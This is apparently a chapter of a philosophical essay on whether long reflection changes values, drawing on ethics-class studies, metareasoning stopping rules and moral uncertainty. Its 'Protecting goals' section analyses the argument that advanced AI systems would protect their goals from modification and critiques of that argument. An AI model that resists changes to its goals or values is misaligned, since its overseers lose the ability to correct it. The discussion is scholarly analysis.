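The best evidence about real conduct comes from an ethics class, described in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020). The researchers divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a related video. The other did the same with an article about giving to charity. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical,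 compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer all expected opinions to change, but they disagreed about purchases. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change, partly because philosophy professors condemn meat more often than other professors do but report eating it about as often. Cokelet and Singer predicted a substantial fall, and the receipts support at least the direction of their prediction. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a news report on the study, meat purchases showed no sign of going back up during the two months of data.

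In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 730 students read and discussed the same article, and half of them also watched an advocacy video. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the 730. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 percent, but stayed constant in a comparison group of 226 students who hadn't had the class. The decline may have been larger among those who saw the video.

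It is less clear that reflection caused the change. The students also got new information and heard their classmates' opinions. In the first study, all the discussion leaders on meat were vegetarians, and some of them told their students so. Some students may have bought less meat because they liked their teacher. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching worked. Still, the result shows that about an hour of reading and discussion can change everyday choices for weeks, which is more than the dilemma experiments would suggest.

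### Small averages and a few large changes

Short periods of reflection typically have small effects, and several of the larger reported effects have failed to replicate. A small average effect can mean that everyone changed a little or that a few people changed a lot. For example, a fall from 52 to 45 percent could mean that every student bought meat about a seventh less often, or that one student in seven gave it up and the rest didn't change. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the study of political questions, 65 of the 590 people asked about fracking (about 11 percent) switched sides, but total support moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points, whichever reasons people read.

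Some people do report large changes. The primatologist Jane Goodall says she became a vegetarian after reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, and Singer himself later gave up the theory of value he had defended for decades. We hear about such cases because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how common large changes are. Overall, reflection seems to make people somewhat more consistent. They usually end up defending roughly what they already thought, but occasionally their views change a great deal.

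Experiments that last a few minutes can't show how such changes add up over years. Suppose an evening of reflection moves a person's view by one unit. If every step goes in the same direction, the view will have moved 1,000 units after 1,000 evenings. If each step is equally likely to go either way, the typical distance is about √1,000, or 32 units. If the person keeps drifting back toward her starting point, she may never get more than a few units away. A one-evening experiment gives the same result in all three cases. The unstable answers to repeated dilemmas look most like the third case, while the meat purchases suggest that some changes last for at least two months.

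Short experiments are also bad at detecting rare events. Imagine that one evening in 500 produces a thought that overturns something a person cares about. An experiment with 1,000 people and one evening each would include about two such cases, too few to noticeably affect the average. But someone who reflected on 1,000 evenings would have an 86 percent chance of at least one:

1 − (499/500)^1,000 ≈ 0.86.

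These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the thousandth evening is as likely to produce such a thought as the first, which may well be false if people keep repeating the same thoughts. Still, it shows that small average effects in the laboratory are compatible with large effects over a lifetime.

No one seems to have randomly assigned people to years of reflection, and it is hard to see how anyone could. People who reflect for years choose to do so, and they also get older, change jobs and make new friends, any of which might change their values. I don't expect more dilemma experiments to solve this problem. Longer follow-ups of classes like the one on meat would help more, especially if they tracked individual students and recorded how much each one kept thinking about the question. Premise 2 is plausible for some people and some questions, but there is little evidence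 about how much difference additional years of thought make.

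## When it is rational to stop thinking

A person can rationally stop thinking before she has settled a question, because thinking takes time and at some point the improvement she can expect in her decision is no longer worth another hour. Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about next and when to stop. A stopping rule is a rule for when to end deliberation and act on the present conclusion. For some simple decisions, researchers have proved limits on how long a thinker following the best possible stopping rule would continue. These limits depend on how much time or other resources each step of thought uses, so they bear on premise 4, the claim that machines may reflect for much longer because their thinking uses less.

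### Paying for thought

In classical decision theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The theory leaves out the time and effort it takes to find that option. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, traces the earliest explicit treatment of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good, who distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality means following the axioms of decision theory regardless of how much time and effort the reasoning takes, while Type II rationality takes both into account. For example, a chess player who finds the best move just after her clock runs out has been rational only in the Type I sense.

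To judge whether a thought is worth the time and effort it takes, we need a way to value it. One way comes from Ronald Howard, who in 1966 valued a piece of information by how much better an agent expects to choose with it than without it. Information that couldn't change the choice is worth nothing, so someone who will take a job whatever the pension turns out to be has no reason to pay for advice about the pension. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would expect to choose if she had no relevant uncertainty left.

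*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that J. E. Matheson applied the idea of valuing information to thinking itself in 1968, and that Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. A calculation adds no evidence about the world, but nobody knows its result before doing it. So an agent can value a calculation as she would a test or a survey, by asking how likely the result is to change her decision and how much the change would be worth.

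Horvitz wanted computers to reason this way in medicine, where delay can hurt the patient. He defined the net value of computation as the increase in the expected quality of the decision minus what is lost by computing for longer. A diagnostic program might recommend a slightly better treatment if it ran for another ten minutes, but the wait isn't worthwhile if the patient gets much worse in the meantime.

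Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated deliberation as a sequence of choices, since one thought often helps only because of the thoughts that follow it. They defined the value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus what the agent loses by spending time and resources on all that thinking. A rational agent does the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning to select computations* that, if more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the expected improvement should be at least what the agent would gain by deciding right after the next computation, and at most the value of perfect information.

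### Satisficing

Herbert Simon doubted that people could do this sort of accounting. The main example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) is a man selling his house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or reject each before he sees the next. He could try to calculate the best policy, or he could decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this satisficing. The standard an option has to meet, called the aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

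Simon knew that one can also describe the sale as an optimization problem in which the seller weighs the cost of further search against its expected return. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he objected that this makes the seller's problem harder, because the seller would have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation that was already too complicated to work out fully. Using an aspiration level takes hardly any calculation. Simon allowed that, in the long run, choice with well-adjusted aspiration levels might even be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included.

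Horvitz replied that simple satisficing rules may do far worse than more careful analysis, especially when the stakes are high. This seems right for any fixed aspiration level. Someone who always accepts the first tolerable treatment will sometimes miss a much better one that another minute of thought would have found.

The two approaches also differ when thinking becomes faster and easier. An agent who weighs the benefits of further thinking against the time and effort it takes generally thinks for longer. An agent with a fixed aspiration level stops at the same satisfactory answer as before, but sooner. If the aspiration level rises because good answers have become easy to find, the satisficer also thinks for longer, by an amount that depends on how quickly the level rises.

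### A formal model of deliberation

Hay and colleagues state the cost-benefit version precisely. An agent has to choose one of several options and is uncertain how good each one is. Before choosing, she can do computations, such as simulating what would happen if she took an option. The model has these parts:

- The state is the list of results of her thinking so far.
- At each state she can do another computation, which costs c and adds a result to the list, or she can stop.
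- If she stops, she takes the option that looks best given the results. Her payoff is that option's expected utility.

If μ_i is the expected utility of option i when she stops, and N is the number of computations she has done, then the best policy maximizes the expected value of

max μ_i − cN.

The cost of computation, c, is measured in the same units as the value of the decision. Treating c as constant is a simplification, since for most people c is higher for an hour of thought at midnight than for an hour in the morning.

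In this model, an agent can simulate an option without taking it. In the better-known bandit problems, named after slot machines, a gambler learns about a machine only by playing it and accepting what it pays. By contrast, a woman wondering whether to give up meat can imagine a year without it while still eating meat, and imagining a bad option takes her no more effort than imagining a good one. Standard bandit algorithms also have no stopping point, whereas a deliberating agent has to act eventually.

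Theorem 5 of the paper limits how long the agent should expect to think:

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ c.

The agent could stop immediately at no cost, so the best policy can't do worse than that. The expected cost of thinking under that policy therefore can't exceed the expected improvement in her choice, which can't exceed the value of perfect information. If perfect information is worth $100 to her and each step costs $1, she should expect to take at most 100 steps. It also follows that the best policy eventually stops with probability one.

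Calculating the best policy can be hard, so an agent might look only one step ahead, stopping unless one more computation would be worth doing if she had to decide right afterwards. By Theorem 7, whenever she would continue under this shortcut, she would also continue under the best policy. The shortcut can therefore make her stop too early, but never too late. She stops too early when no single result could change her mind but several together could. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an official deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving people where they are, but two or more might be.

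### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two options. One is certain to be worth 0.5. The other is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent doesn't know its success rate, so she treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each simulation of the second option succeeds with the same probability as the option itself.

At the start both options look equally good, since the average success rate is 0.5. After a successful simulation, the unknown option's expected value rises to 2/3, and she would take it. After a failure it falls to 1/3, and she would take the sure option. The two results are equally likely, so with one simulation she expects to get

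½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12.

Without the simulation she expects 6/12, so the simulation is worth 1/12, or about 0.083. She should run it if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

Later simulations generally tell her less, because she already has results to combine them with. After n simulations, the next one alone can improve her expected payoff by at most

λ(1 − λ) ÷ (n + 3),

where λ is the value of the sure option, here 0.5. With n = 0 this is the 1/12 again. Once n is large enough that the expression is no greater than c, no single simulation is worth running, and this will also be true at every later step. Hay and colleagues prove that when one-step lookahead would stop at every state the agent could still reach, the best policy stops too. Solving for n gives Theorem 10, which applies when one option has a known value and the other has a uniform prior like this one. The best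 policy never runs more than

λ(1 − λ) ÷ c − 3

simulations. For c = 0.01, this comes to 0.25 ÷ 0.01 − 3 = 22.

Theorem 5 limits the average number of simulations rather than the maximum. If she knew in advance whether the unknown option would succeed, she would expect 0.75 instead of 0.5, so perfect information is worth 0.25. When c = 0.01, that limits the average to 25 simulations, which adds nothing because the maximum is already 22. But simulations can at best reveal the option's success rate, not whether it will succeed this time. Knowing the rate is worth only 0.125, because the rate is above 0.5 half the time, and is then 0.25 above it on average. The proof of Theorem 5 also works with this smaller figure, which gives the last column of the table.

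| Cost per simulation (c) | Maximum number of simulations | Limit on the average number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 22 | 12.5 |
| 0.0001 | 2,497 | 1,250 |
| 0.000001 | 249,997 | 125,000 |

### What a cheap thinker should do

When each simulation requires 10,000 times fewer resources, the upper limit on how many are worth running becomes roughly 10,000 times higher. The table shows only this limit. The best policy may need far less thinking, so a machine that uses very few resources per simulation should not necessarily think for 10,000 times as long as a person.

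With c = 0.01, we can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the 22nd simulation. The agent runs two simulations and stops if they agree. If they disagree, she runs two more and stops if the total is then three to one. If the total is tied, she runs a fifth and goes with the majority. She therefore runs at most five simulations, and 2.8 on average. When c is smaller, the average is still well below the ceiling, because only an option with a success rate very close to 0.5 keeps her undecided for long.

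There is also little left to gain from thinking longer. Those 2.8 simulations raise the agent's expected payoff by about 0.105, before the deduction for running them, and knowing the success rate exactly would raise it by 0.125. A thinker who could run many more simulations could therefore improve on the agent's choices by only about 0.02 on average. Still, after so few simulations the agent picks the worse option one time in six. The other thinker would nearly always pick the better one, so the two would choose differently in about a sixth of cases, but rarely when the choice mattered much. If reflection on values were like this example, long reflection would change a fair number of verdicts, mostly on close questions.

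An agent that can think at very little cost may still stop early if its stopping rule is bad. Suppose the agent in the example looks only one step ahead. After one success, her estimate for the unknown option is 2/3, above the sure option's 0.5. A failure next would lower it to 0.5, which only ties the sure option, so no single result would give her a reason to switch. She therefore assigns the second simulation no value and stops, even if it costs a millionth of a cent. But two failures in a row would lower the estimate to 0.4, and switching would then help. With c = 0.01, planning to run one more simulation, and another if that one fails, is worth about 0.017 and costs about 0.013 on average, so she ought to continue.

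People can make the same mistake about their values. Someone who doubts that one more evening of thought would change her mind about eating meat may well be right about that evening but wrong to conclude that further thought is pointless. A machine that judged each stretch of reasoning separately would make the same mistake, no matter how little time or compute its reasoning took.

How much longer a cheap thinker should continue depends on how quickly the returns to thinking fall. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a program that improves its answer steadily while delay costs c per second. The best time to stop is when one more second improves the answer by exactly as much as the delay costs. In one of their models, the value of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), where a complete answer is worth 1 and k measures how fast the program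 works. The best stopping time is then

t = ln(k ÷ c) ÷ k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds. If the penalty for delay doubles to c = 0.08, it should run for only 2.23 seconds. Each time c becomes a hundred times smaller, the best running time increases by only 46 seconds. Even with c = 0.000001, the program should stop after about two minutes, because by then its answer is almost complete.

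Horvitz and Breese also consider a program whose remaining error shrinks more slowly. If the error is inversely proportional to running time, then cutting the loss from each second of delay to a hundredth makes the best running time ten times longer. So when that loss falls a hundredfold, the right amount of thinking might rise by a constant amount, by a factor of ten, or in principle by a factor of about a hundred, depending on the problem. Nobody has measured which of these patterns, if any, describes reflection on values, so we can hardly tell from the low price of a token how long a rational machine would reflect.

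The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much thinking an agent has done. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, examined about 200 million positions per second when it beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Callaway and colleagues note that Kasparov nearly matched it while examining about three per second. He could do so mostly because of which positions he chose to think about.

### Deliberation without a fixed limit

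In some problems, there is no maximum number of steps that even a perfectly rational agent might take. Hay and colleagues change the example so that the agent knows the unknown option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and each failure halves them, so ten successes and ten failures leave her as uncertain as when she began.

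Here she learns nothing from mixed results, whereas in the earlier example a long run of them would have shown that the success rate was close to 0.5 and that the choice hardly mattered. If simulations take little enough effort to be worth starting, they are worth continuing whenever successes and failures are equal, however many she has run. If the effort is small enough, they are also worth continuing when one side leads by a single result. The lead can keep returning to zero, so there is no number of simulations after which she should always stop.

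Very long runs are exponentially unlikely, and Theorem 5 still limits the average. But an unlucky agent could rationally spend more on deciding than the decision is worth. She can't recover the money she paid for earlier simulations, so at each tie she faces the same choice as at the beginning. The common advice never to spend more on a decision than is at stake is therefore good advice about how much to expect to spend, but not about when to stop.

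### How close people come

Psychologists call a strategy resource-rational if it makes the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) defines a strategy's resource-rationality as the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of the time and mental effort it takes. This is the same trade-off as in the model of deliberation above, except that a human brain must be able to carry out the strategy.

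Thoughts are hard to observe, so in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues had people plan by clicking. Each of 51 participants solved 30 puzzles in which they chose a three-step route through a map. Every location hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants could click on a location to reveal its value, which took one point off their score, and could stop and choose a route whenever they liked. The researchers calculated the best possible clicking policy and compared people's clicks with it.

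People earned 6.54 points per puzzle, about 70 percent of the 9.33 the best policy would have earned. They almost always picked the best route given what they had uncovered, so the shortfall came from how they planned. About 45 percent of their planning decisions were suboptimal, but most of these mistakes were small. On average, their clicks achieved 86.8 percent of the highest possible value of computation.

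Participants tended to plan too little. Stopping too early accounted for 28.3 percent of their departures from the best policy, and stopping too late for 6.3 percent. In the remaining cases they clicked on the wrong location. For example, they usually revealed the first step of a route before the second, although both were equally informative.

Like the best policy, though less consistently, people accepted a worse route after eight clicks than after two. The best policy does this because further clicks become less likely to help as it gathers information. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level would have required the same score throughout. The result is probably compatible with Simon's view, since he expected aspiration levels to fall when good options proved hard to find.

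In a second experiment, the researchers changed where the large gains and losses were. 95 percent of first clicks went to the ends of the routes when the large gains and losses were there, compared with 0.3 percent when they were near the start. So people adjusted what they thought about to suit the problem rather than following one habitual order.

The optimal model predicted people's clicks better than any of its rivals, but all the models left most of the variation unexplained. Some participants did almost as well as the best policy, while others achieved almost none of the possible value. "Too early" here means too early when each click deducts one point. Participants may also have found the puzzles boring. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by making everyone spend at least seven seconds on each puzzle, but waiting is less tiring than planning. A participant who also took her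 effort into account might have stopped at the right time by her own standards.

Other evidence suggests that people could do better with the brains they have. Skirzyński and colleagues used a computer to find near-optimal planning strategies and turned them into flowcharts. In three large experiments, people who received a flowchart planned significantly better. If they had already been making the best use of their abilities, simple instructions shouldn't have helped much, unless the hard part was finding the strategy rather than following it.

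These findings modestly support premise 1. In these puzzles, people stop when more thought seems unlikely to be worthwhile, and they tend to stop early. But a question about one's values is very different from a three-step puzzle, because in the puzzle the experimenter announces what each click costs, every click gives a definite result, and the participant learns her score.

### A fixed scale of value

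The model also needs a fixed scale of value, which the puzzles supply. The agent uses this scale to decide which option looks best, to work out what perfect information would be worth, and to compare an improvement in her decision with the cost of thinking. For this reason, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues put the costs of thinking and acting in the same "currency" in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. Their example is a Mars rover that has to decide how long to plan while a sandstorm approaches. Unless a better plan, a flat battery and a damaged rover are all on one scale, there is no answer to whether another minute of planning is worthwhile. (Lin and colleagues also point out that working out the best time to stop itself takes time, which threatens an endless regress.)

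A computation in the model can change the agent's beliefs about how well an option will do on this scale, but not the scale itself. In the worked example, the agent may come to think that the unknown option succeeds more often than she expected, but not that success is bad or that the sure option was worth 0.2 all along.

Simon doubted that people have such a scale even for ordinary decisions. The published version of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists a "stable system of preferences" among economists' assumptions about rational people. Simon had found a counterexample in the 1930s while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly and seemed to agree about their purpose, but kept arguing about whether to spend money on maintenance or on supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared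 what an extra dollar achieved in each use. They couldn't, because the public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played together with adult guidance.

Simon proposed that a person with several values that have no common measure set an aspiration level for each. Someone choosing a job could look for one with an acceptable salary, climate and type of work, without deciding how many dollars a pleasant climate is worth. She can stop looking when she finds such a job, but this method gives her no way to calculate whether stopping there was worthwhile.

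The cost-benefit model can still apply to much of people's thinking about moral questions. Suppose a woman knows how much she cares about animals' suffering compared with meals with her family, and is unsure only whether fish feel pain and whether her shopping affects what farms produce. Her values are fixed, so she can ask whether another hour of reading is likely to change what she buys. But if she is trying to decide how much animals' suffering should matter to her, her thinking may change the values she would use to judge whether that hour is worthwhile.

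## Why stopping is harder to justify when the values themselves are in question

The cost-benefit rule for ending deliberation can be applied to choosing a plan of life, including a career and the aims that come with it, as well as to single decisions. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) says that a person should ideally pick the plan she would choose after careful reflection, with all the relevant facts and a vivid idea of what carrying out each plan would be like. He calls this choosing with deliberative rationality. Because real people have less information and limited time, he says they should deliberate only until the likely benefits of a better plan no longer justify the time and effort. He cites Simon and agrees that a satisfactory plan is often good enough. He adds that disliking deliberation is not irrational if a person is prepared to accept the consequences, but becomes irrational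 when it leads her into trouble that, on consideration, she would admit she should have avoided by thinking ahead.

To apply this rule, a person must be able to judge how much a better plan would be worth. Rawls assumes that she can. On his account, she knows roughly what she wants now and will want later, can judge how much she wants each thing, and ranks any two plans consistently.

The rule can apply to some reflection on values. Rawls notes that an aim may rest on a false belief, an aversion may come from an accidental association in childhood, and a craving may be an overreaction to earlier deprivation. A man who hoards money because he grew up poor might find that he cares less about security than he thought. He can sensibly ask whether an evening of such reflection is worthwhile, because he can judge it by his other wants.

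Stopping is harder to justify when the values used to judge whether more thought is worthwhile are themselves in doubt. The woman deciding how much animals' suffering should matter to her currently gives it little weight, so she expects little benefit from another hour on the question, and she stops. If she had continued and come to think that it matters enormously, she would regard stopping as a serious mistake. Asking what she would admit "on consideration" doesn't help, because her answer depends on whether the consideration has already changed her values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same point about a machine that needs a criterion for choosing between paperclips and thumbtacks.

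### What moral information is worth

One response is to treat the choice between values as a question with an unknown answer. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that a person can work out the value of progress on such a question the way an ice-cream seller works out the value of a weather forecast. They define moral information as anything that should change her confidence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience. Its value is how much she expects it to improve her decision, weighting each moral view by her confidence in it.

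Their main example is the leader of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She thinks a malaria charity provides one extra year of healthy human life for every $100, and that $100 given to campaigns against battery cages lets 3,800 hens live for a year outside a cage. She is 99 percent sure that the hens' better year has no moral value, but gives a 1 percent chance to the view that each one is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. A $10 million grant to the malaria charity is worth 100,000 years of healthy life, and the same grant for the hens is worth 38,000 in expectation, so she should fund the malaria charity. But if the view that favors the hens is right, the hen grant is worth 3.8 million years, or 3.7 million more than the malaria grant. A 1 percent chance of gaining 3.7 million years is worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million through the malaria charity. So she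 should be willing to spend up to that much to settle the question before giving away the $10 million.

She cannot get certainty, and the value of moral information falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If she thinks the majority of philosophers is right about such questions 90 percent of the time, learning the majority's view is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75 percent it is worth about $300,000. At 70 percent it is worth nothing, because she would still favor the malaria charity even if the majority sided with the hens. Someone who thinks moral reflection is this unreliable has no reason to do more of it for the sake of this decision, however little time or money it takes.

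The reliability of reflection therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to estimate. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that a person look at how often her past research changed her moral views and how much difference the changes made. They credit the philosopher Christian Tarsney with the objection that frequent changes may just show overconfidence. They reply that overconfidence, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Both points seem right, so a person's record is an ambiguous guide to how reliable her reflection is. People also give unstable answers when they face the same moral dilemma more than once, which is another reason not to count every change as learning.

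### The same decision with uncertain and fixed values

Suppose Nadia can stay near her elderly parents or take a job abroad treating people who have no other doctor. On view A, duties to family come first. On view B, she should help whoever needs it most. To keep the numbers simple, each option has value only on the view that recommends it.

| | Stay | Go abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| View A | 10 | 0 |
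| View B | 0 | 12 |

Nadia is 60 percent confident in A and 40 percent confident in B. Staying is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her in expectation, and going is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so if she had to decide now she would stay. If she could first find out which view is right, she would expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8.

Settling the question is therefore worth 10.8 − 6 = 4.8. All of that gain comes from the 40 percent chance of learning that B is right, in which case she goes abroad and gets 12 instead of 0.

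Her sister Ruth faces the same choice but is certain of A. She foresees a 40 percent chance that a month of hard thinking would convert her to B, and she knows that she would then leave. If she doesn't reflect, she stays and gets 10. If she does, she expects

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So reflection would leave Ruth worse off by 4, before counting the month. The sisters are equally likely to end up abroad if they reflect, but Nadia sees that as finding out she was wrong, whereas Ruth sees it as abandoning her parents.

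If Ruth expects to find good reasons for B, she shouldn't be certain of A now. But her position could be coherent if she expects something other than good reasons to convert her, such as exhaustion or a persuasive friend. It could also be coherent if A is a desire rather than a belief. She may simply want her parents to be looked after, in which case there is nothing for her to be mistaken about. Similarly, a machine might want paperclips without believing that they are objectively good, so an argument that they aren't would give it no reason to stop wanting them.

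The result also seems to conflict with a standard theorem. As Bostrom notes, information never has negative value in the usual formal models, since the agent can always ignore it. But those models hold the agent's scale of value fixed. If Ruth converts, she will use what she has learned to pursue B, and her present self will be unable to stop her.

Reflection could also leave Nadia worse off. Suppose that it leads her to the correct view with probability r, whichever view is correct, and that she always acts on the result. She then expects 10.8r, which is better than the 6 she gets without reflecting only if r is above about 0.56. If r is 0.5, she expects 5.4 and would do better not to reflect. She could avoid the loss by ignoring a conclusion she knew to be unreliable, but the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can't always do that. Someone who treats her values as a best guess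 should therefore want to reflect when the reflection is likely to be reliable, and should avoid the kind that would persuade her whether or not its conclusions were true.

### Protecting goals

Ruth's calculation has the same structure as a well-known argument about machines. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against everything it now wants. Bostrom's goal-content integrity rests on the same reasoning. Both arguments mainly concern goal changes in general, but if thinking about a goal can change it, an agent that protects its goals has to be careful about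 thinking too.

A machine would still have a reason to reflect on what its goals are. Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves closely, since their designers may have left the goals implicit in complicated code, and a system can't protect a goal it hasn't identified. So a machine might think for a very long time about what its goal requires and hardly at all about whether to keep it. These two questions may be hard to keep separate, because reinterpreting a goal, as Totschnig's paperclip maker might, can change behavior as much as a new goal would.

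Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and concluded that the ability to modify oneself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the modification and judges them by its current utility function. If Ruth instead judged each future by the values she would hold in it, she would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8 from reflecting, compared with 10 from not reflecting, and would welcome the month of thought. But by the same standard she should prefer a pill that was certain to convert her to B, which would bring her 12, and she should prefer even more a pill that made her assign a value of 1,000 to sitting in a chair. Everitt and colleagues warn about this kind of switch to easier goals. An agent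 needs some reason to think its later values are better than its present ones, beyond the fact that it will be satisfied once it has them.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, not to keep those goals. If someone gives up a goal on Monday and does nothing about it on Tuesday, she hasn't failed to pursue any goal she has on Tuesday, so she isn't irrational at any point.

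In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic describes a woman who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it now won't be, so her decision is already instrumentally irrational. This reply seems right for any goal about how the world will be later, which includes most of the goals in these debates. Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and says that the paper doesn't predict what an AI system would do. The paper's argument may show that an agent could drop a goal without breaking a rule of rationality, but it gives little reason to expect that a planning agent would.

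Another objection is that the tendency may be weak. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out what it would probably do. He finds a bias toward preserving its desires, but this only means that the agent is more likely to preserve them than if it chose at random from its options. Preserving them may still be far from likely. He also describes an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it replaces this goal with that of pressing the right one. The agent should press the left button anyway, because it can keep its goal only by never acting on it.

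The argument also assumes that machines have goals of a particular form. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* points out that many AI systems pursue goals they either achieve or don't, such as making enough paperclips, rather than maximizing a quantity. It adds that there is no widely agreed mechanism for these systems to add new goals, or for a utility maximizer to derive a new final utility function. A machine might therefore keep its goals without any reasoning like Ruth's, because it has no way to revise them. Language models fit neither description neatly, since their developers train them on text and feedback rather than writing a utility function into them.

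The goal-protection argument is sound for an agent that judges all its plans by a definite goal about the future. It has little bearing on an agent that is unsure what to value. If Nadia protected view A from every argument, she would give up the 4.8 she expects to gain.

### Comparing value across moral views

Nadia's 4.8 depends on the table putting the 10 that view A gives to staying and the 12 that view B gives to going on a single scale, but neither view provides a way to convert its units into the other's. If a unit on B were worth ten times as much, going abroad would score 120 on B. Nadia would then go abroad unless she learned that A was right, and settling the question would be worth 6. If a unit on B were worth a tenth as much, settling it would be worth 0.48.

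The difference can be much larger. In another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a student could become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 percent each, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers' lives. Improving a life by 30 percent counts as 0.3 of saving one. She is 95 percent confident that a benefit to her family matters 100 times as much as the same benefit to a stranger, and 5 percent confident that the two matter equally. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume that helping her family has the same value on both views, so if the impartial view is right, helping strangers matters 100 times as much as she thought. On that assumption, she should be willing to spend a little over 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics if this would tell her which view is right.

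Suppose instead that saving a stranger has the same value on both views, so impartiality would mean her relatives matter 100 times less than she thought. Her doubt is still 5 percent, and each view still ranks the careers as before. But if she learned that impartiality was right, switching careers would gain her 100 − 6.6 = 93.4 units instead of 9,340. Settling the question would be worth about three and a half months of her career. The two moral views don't seem to determine which comparison is correct.

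MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend comparisons between many moral theories, but they accept that conclusions about particular cases often require controversial assumptions about how the theories compare. For theories that can't be compared, they propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance. If staying and going were the only options, this would lower Nadia's 12 to 10 and the value of settling the question to 4. That gives her a number to work with, but she might reasonably wonder why every moral view should have the same variance.

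Ruth has no such problem, because she judges both outcomes by A and so expects to lose 4 whatever scale B uses. Calculating whether to reflect is therefore far easier for an agent with fixed values than for one that is uncertain about its values. This doesn't make the fixed values any better, but designers who want predictable machines may find it attractive.

### Values that only the later self has

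Even an agent willing to give weight to her later values may not know what they will be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that lead to a new kind of experience. A person can't know what the experience is like until she has it, and having it may change what she cares about most. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. A childless woman can't work out by imagining life as a mother how much she would value it, and she would find out only after having a child.

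Parents can tell a childless woman who is deciding whether to have children that they are glad they had theirs. But becoming a parent may have produced the values by which they now judge it, and she might be equally glad of a childless life. Rawls's principle of responsibility to oneself has the same limitation. He holds that a person should choose so that she can affirm her plan at every stage of her life, which rules out plans she would come to regret. If she would affirm either life after choosing it, the principle gives her no reason to prefer one. He also says that we choose among future desires in the light of our present ones, which favors the woman's current values only because she holds them when she decides.

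Bostrom suggests that some people who choose to have children already have a final value that supports the change, such as wanting to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Paul's own proposal, which is similar, is that a person can choose based on whether she wants to discover what the new life and new preferences would be like. Both suggestions make the choice rational by appealing to something the person wants now, so they don't help someone who lacks any such desire.

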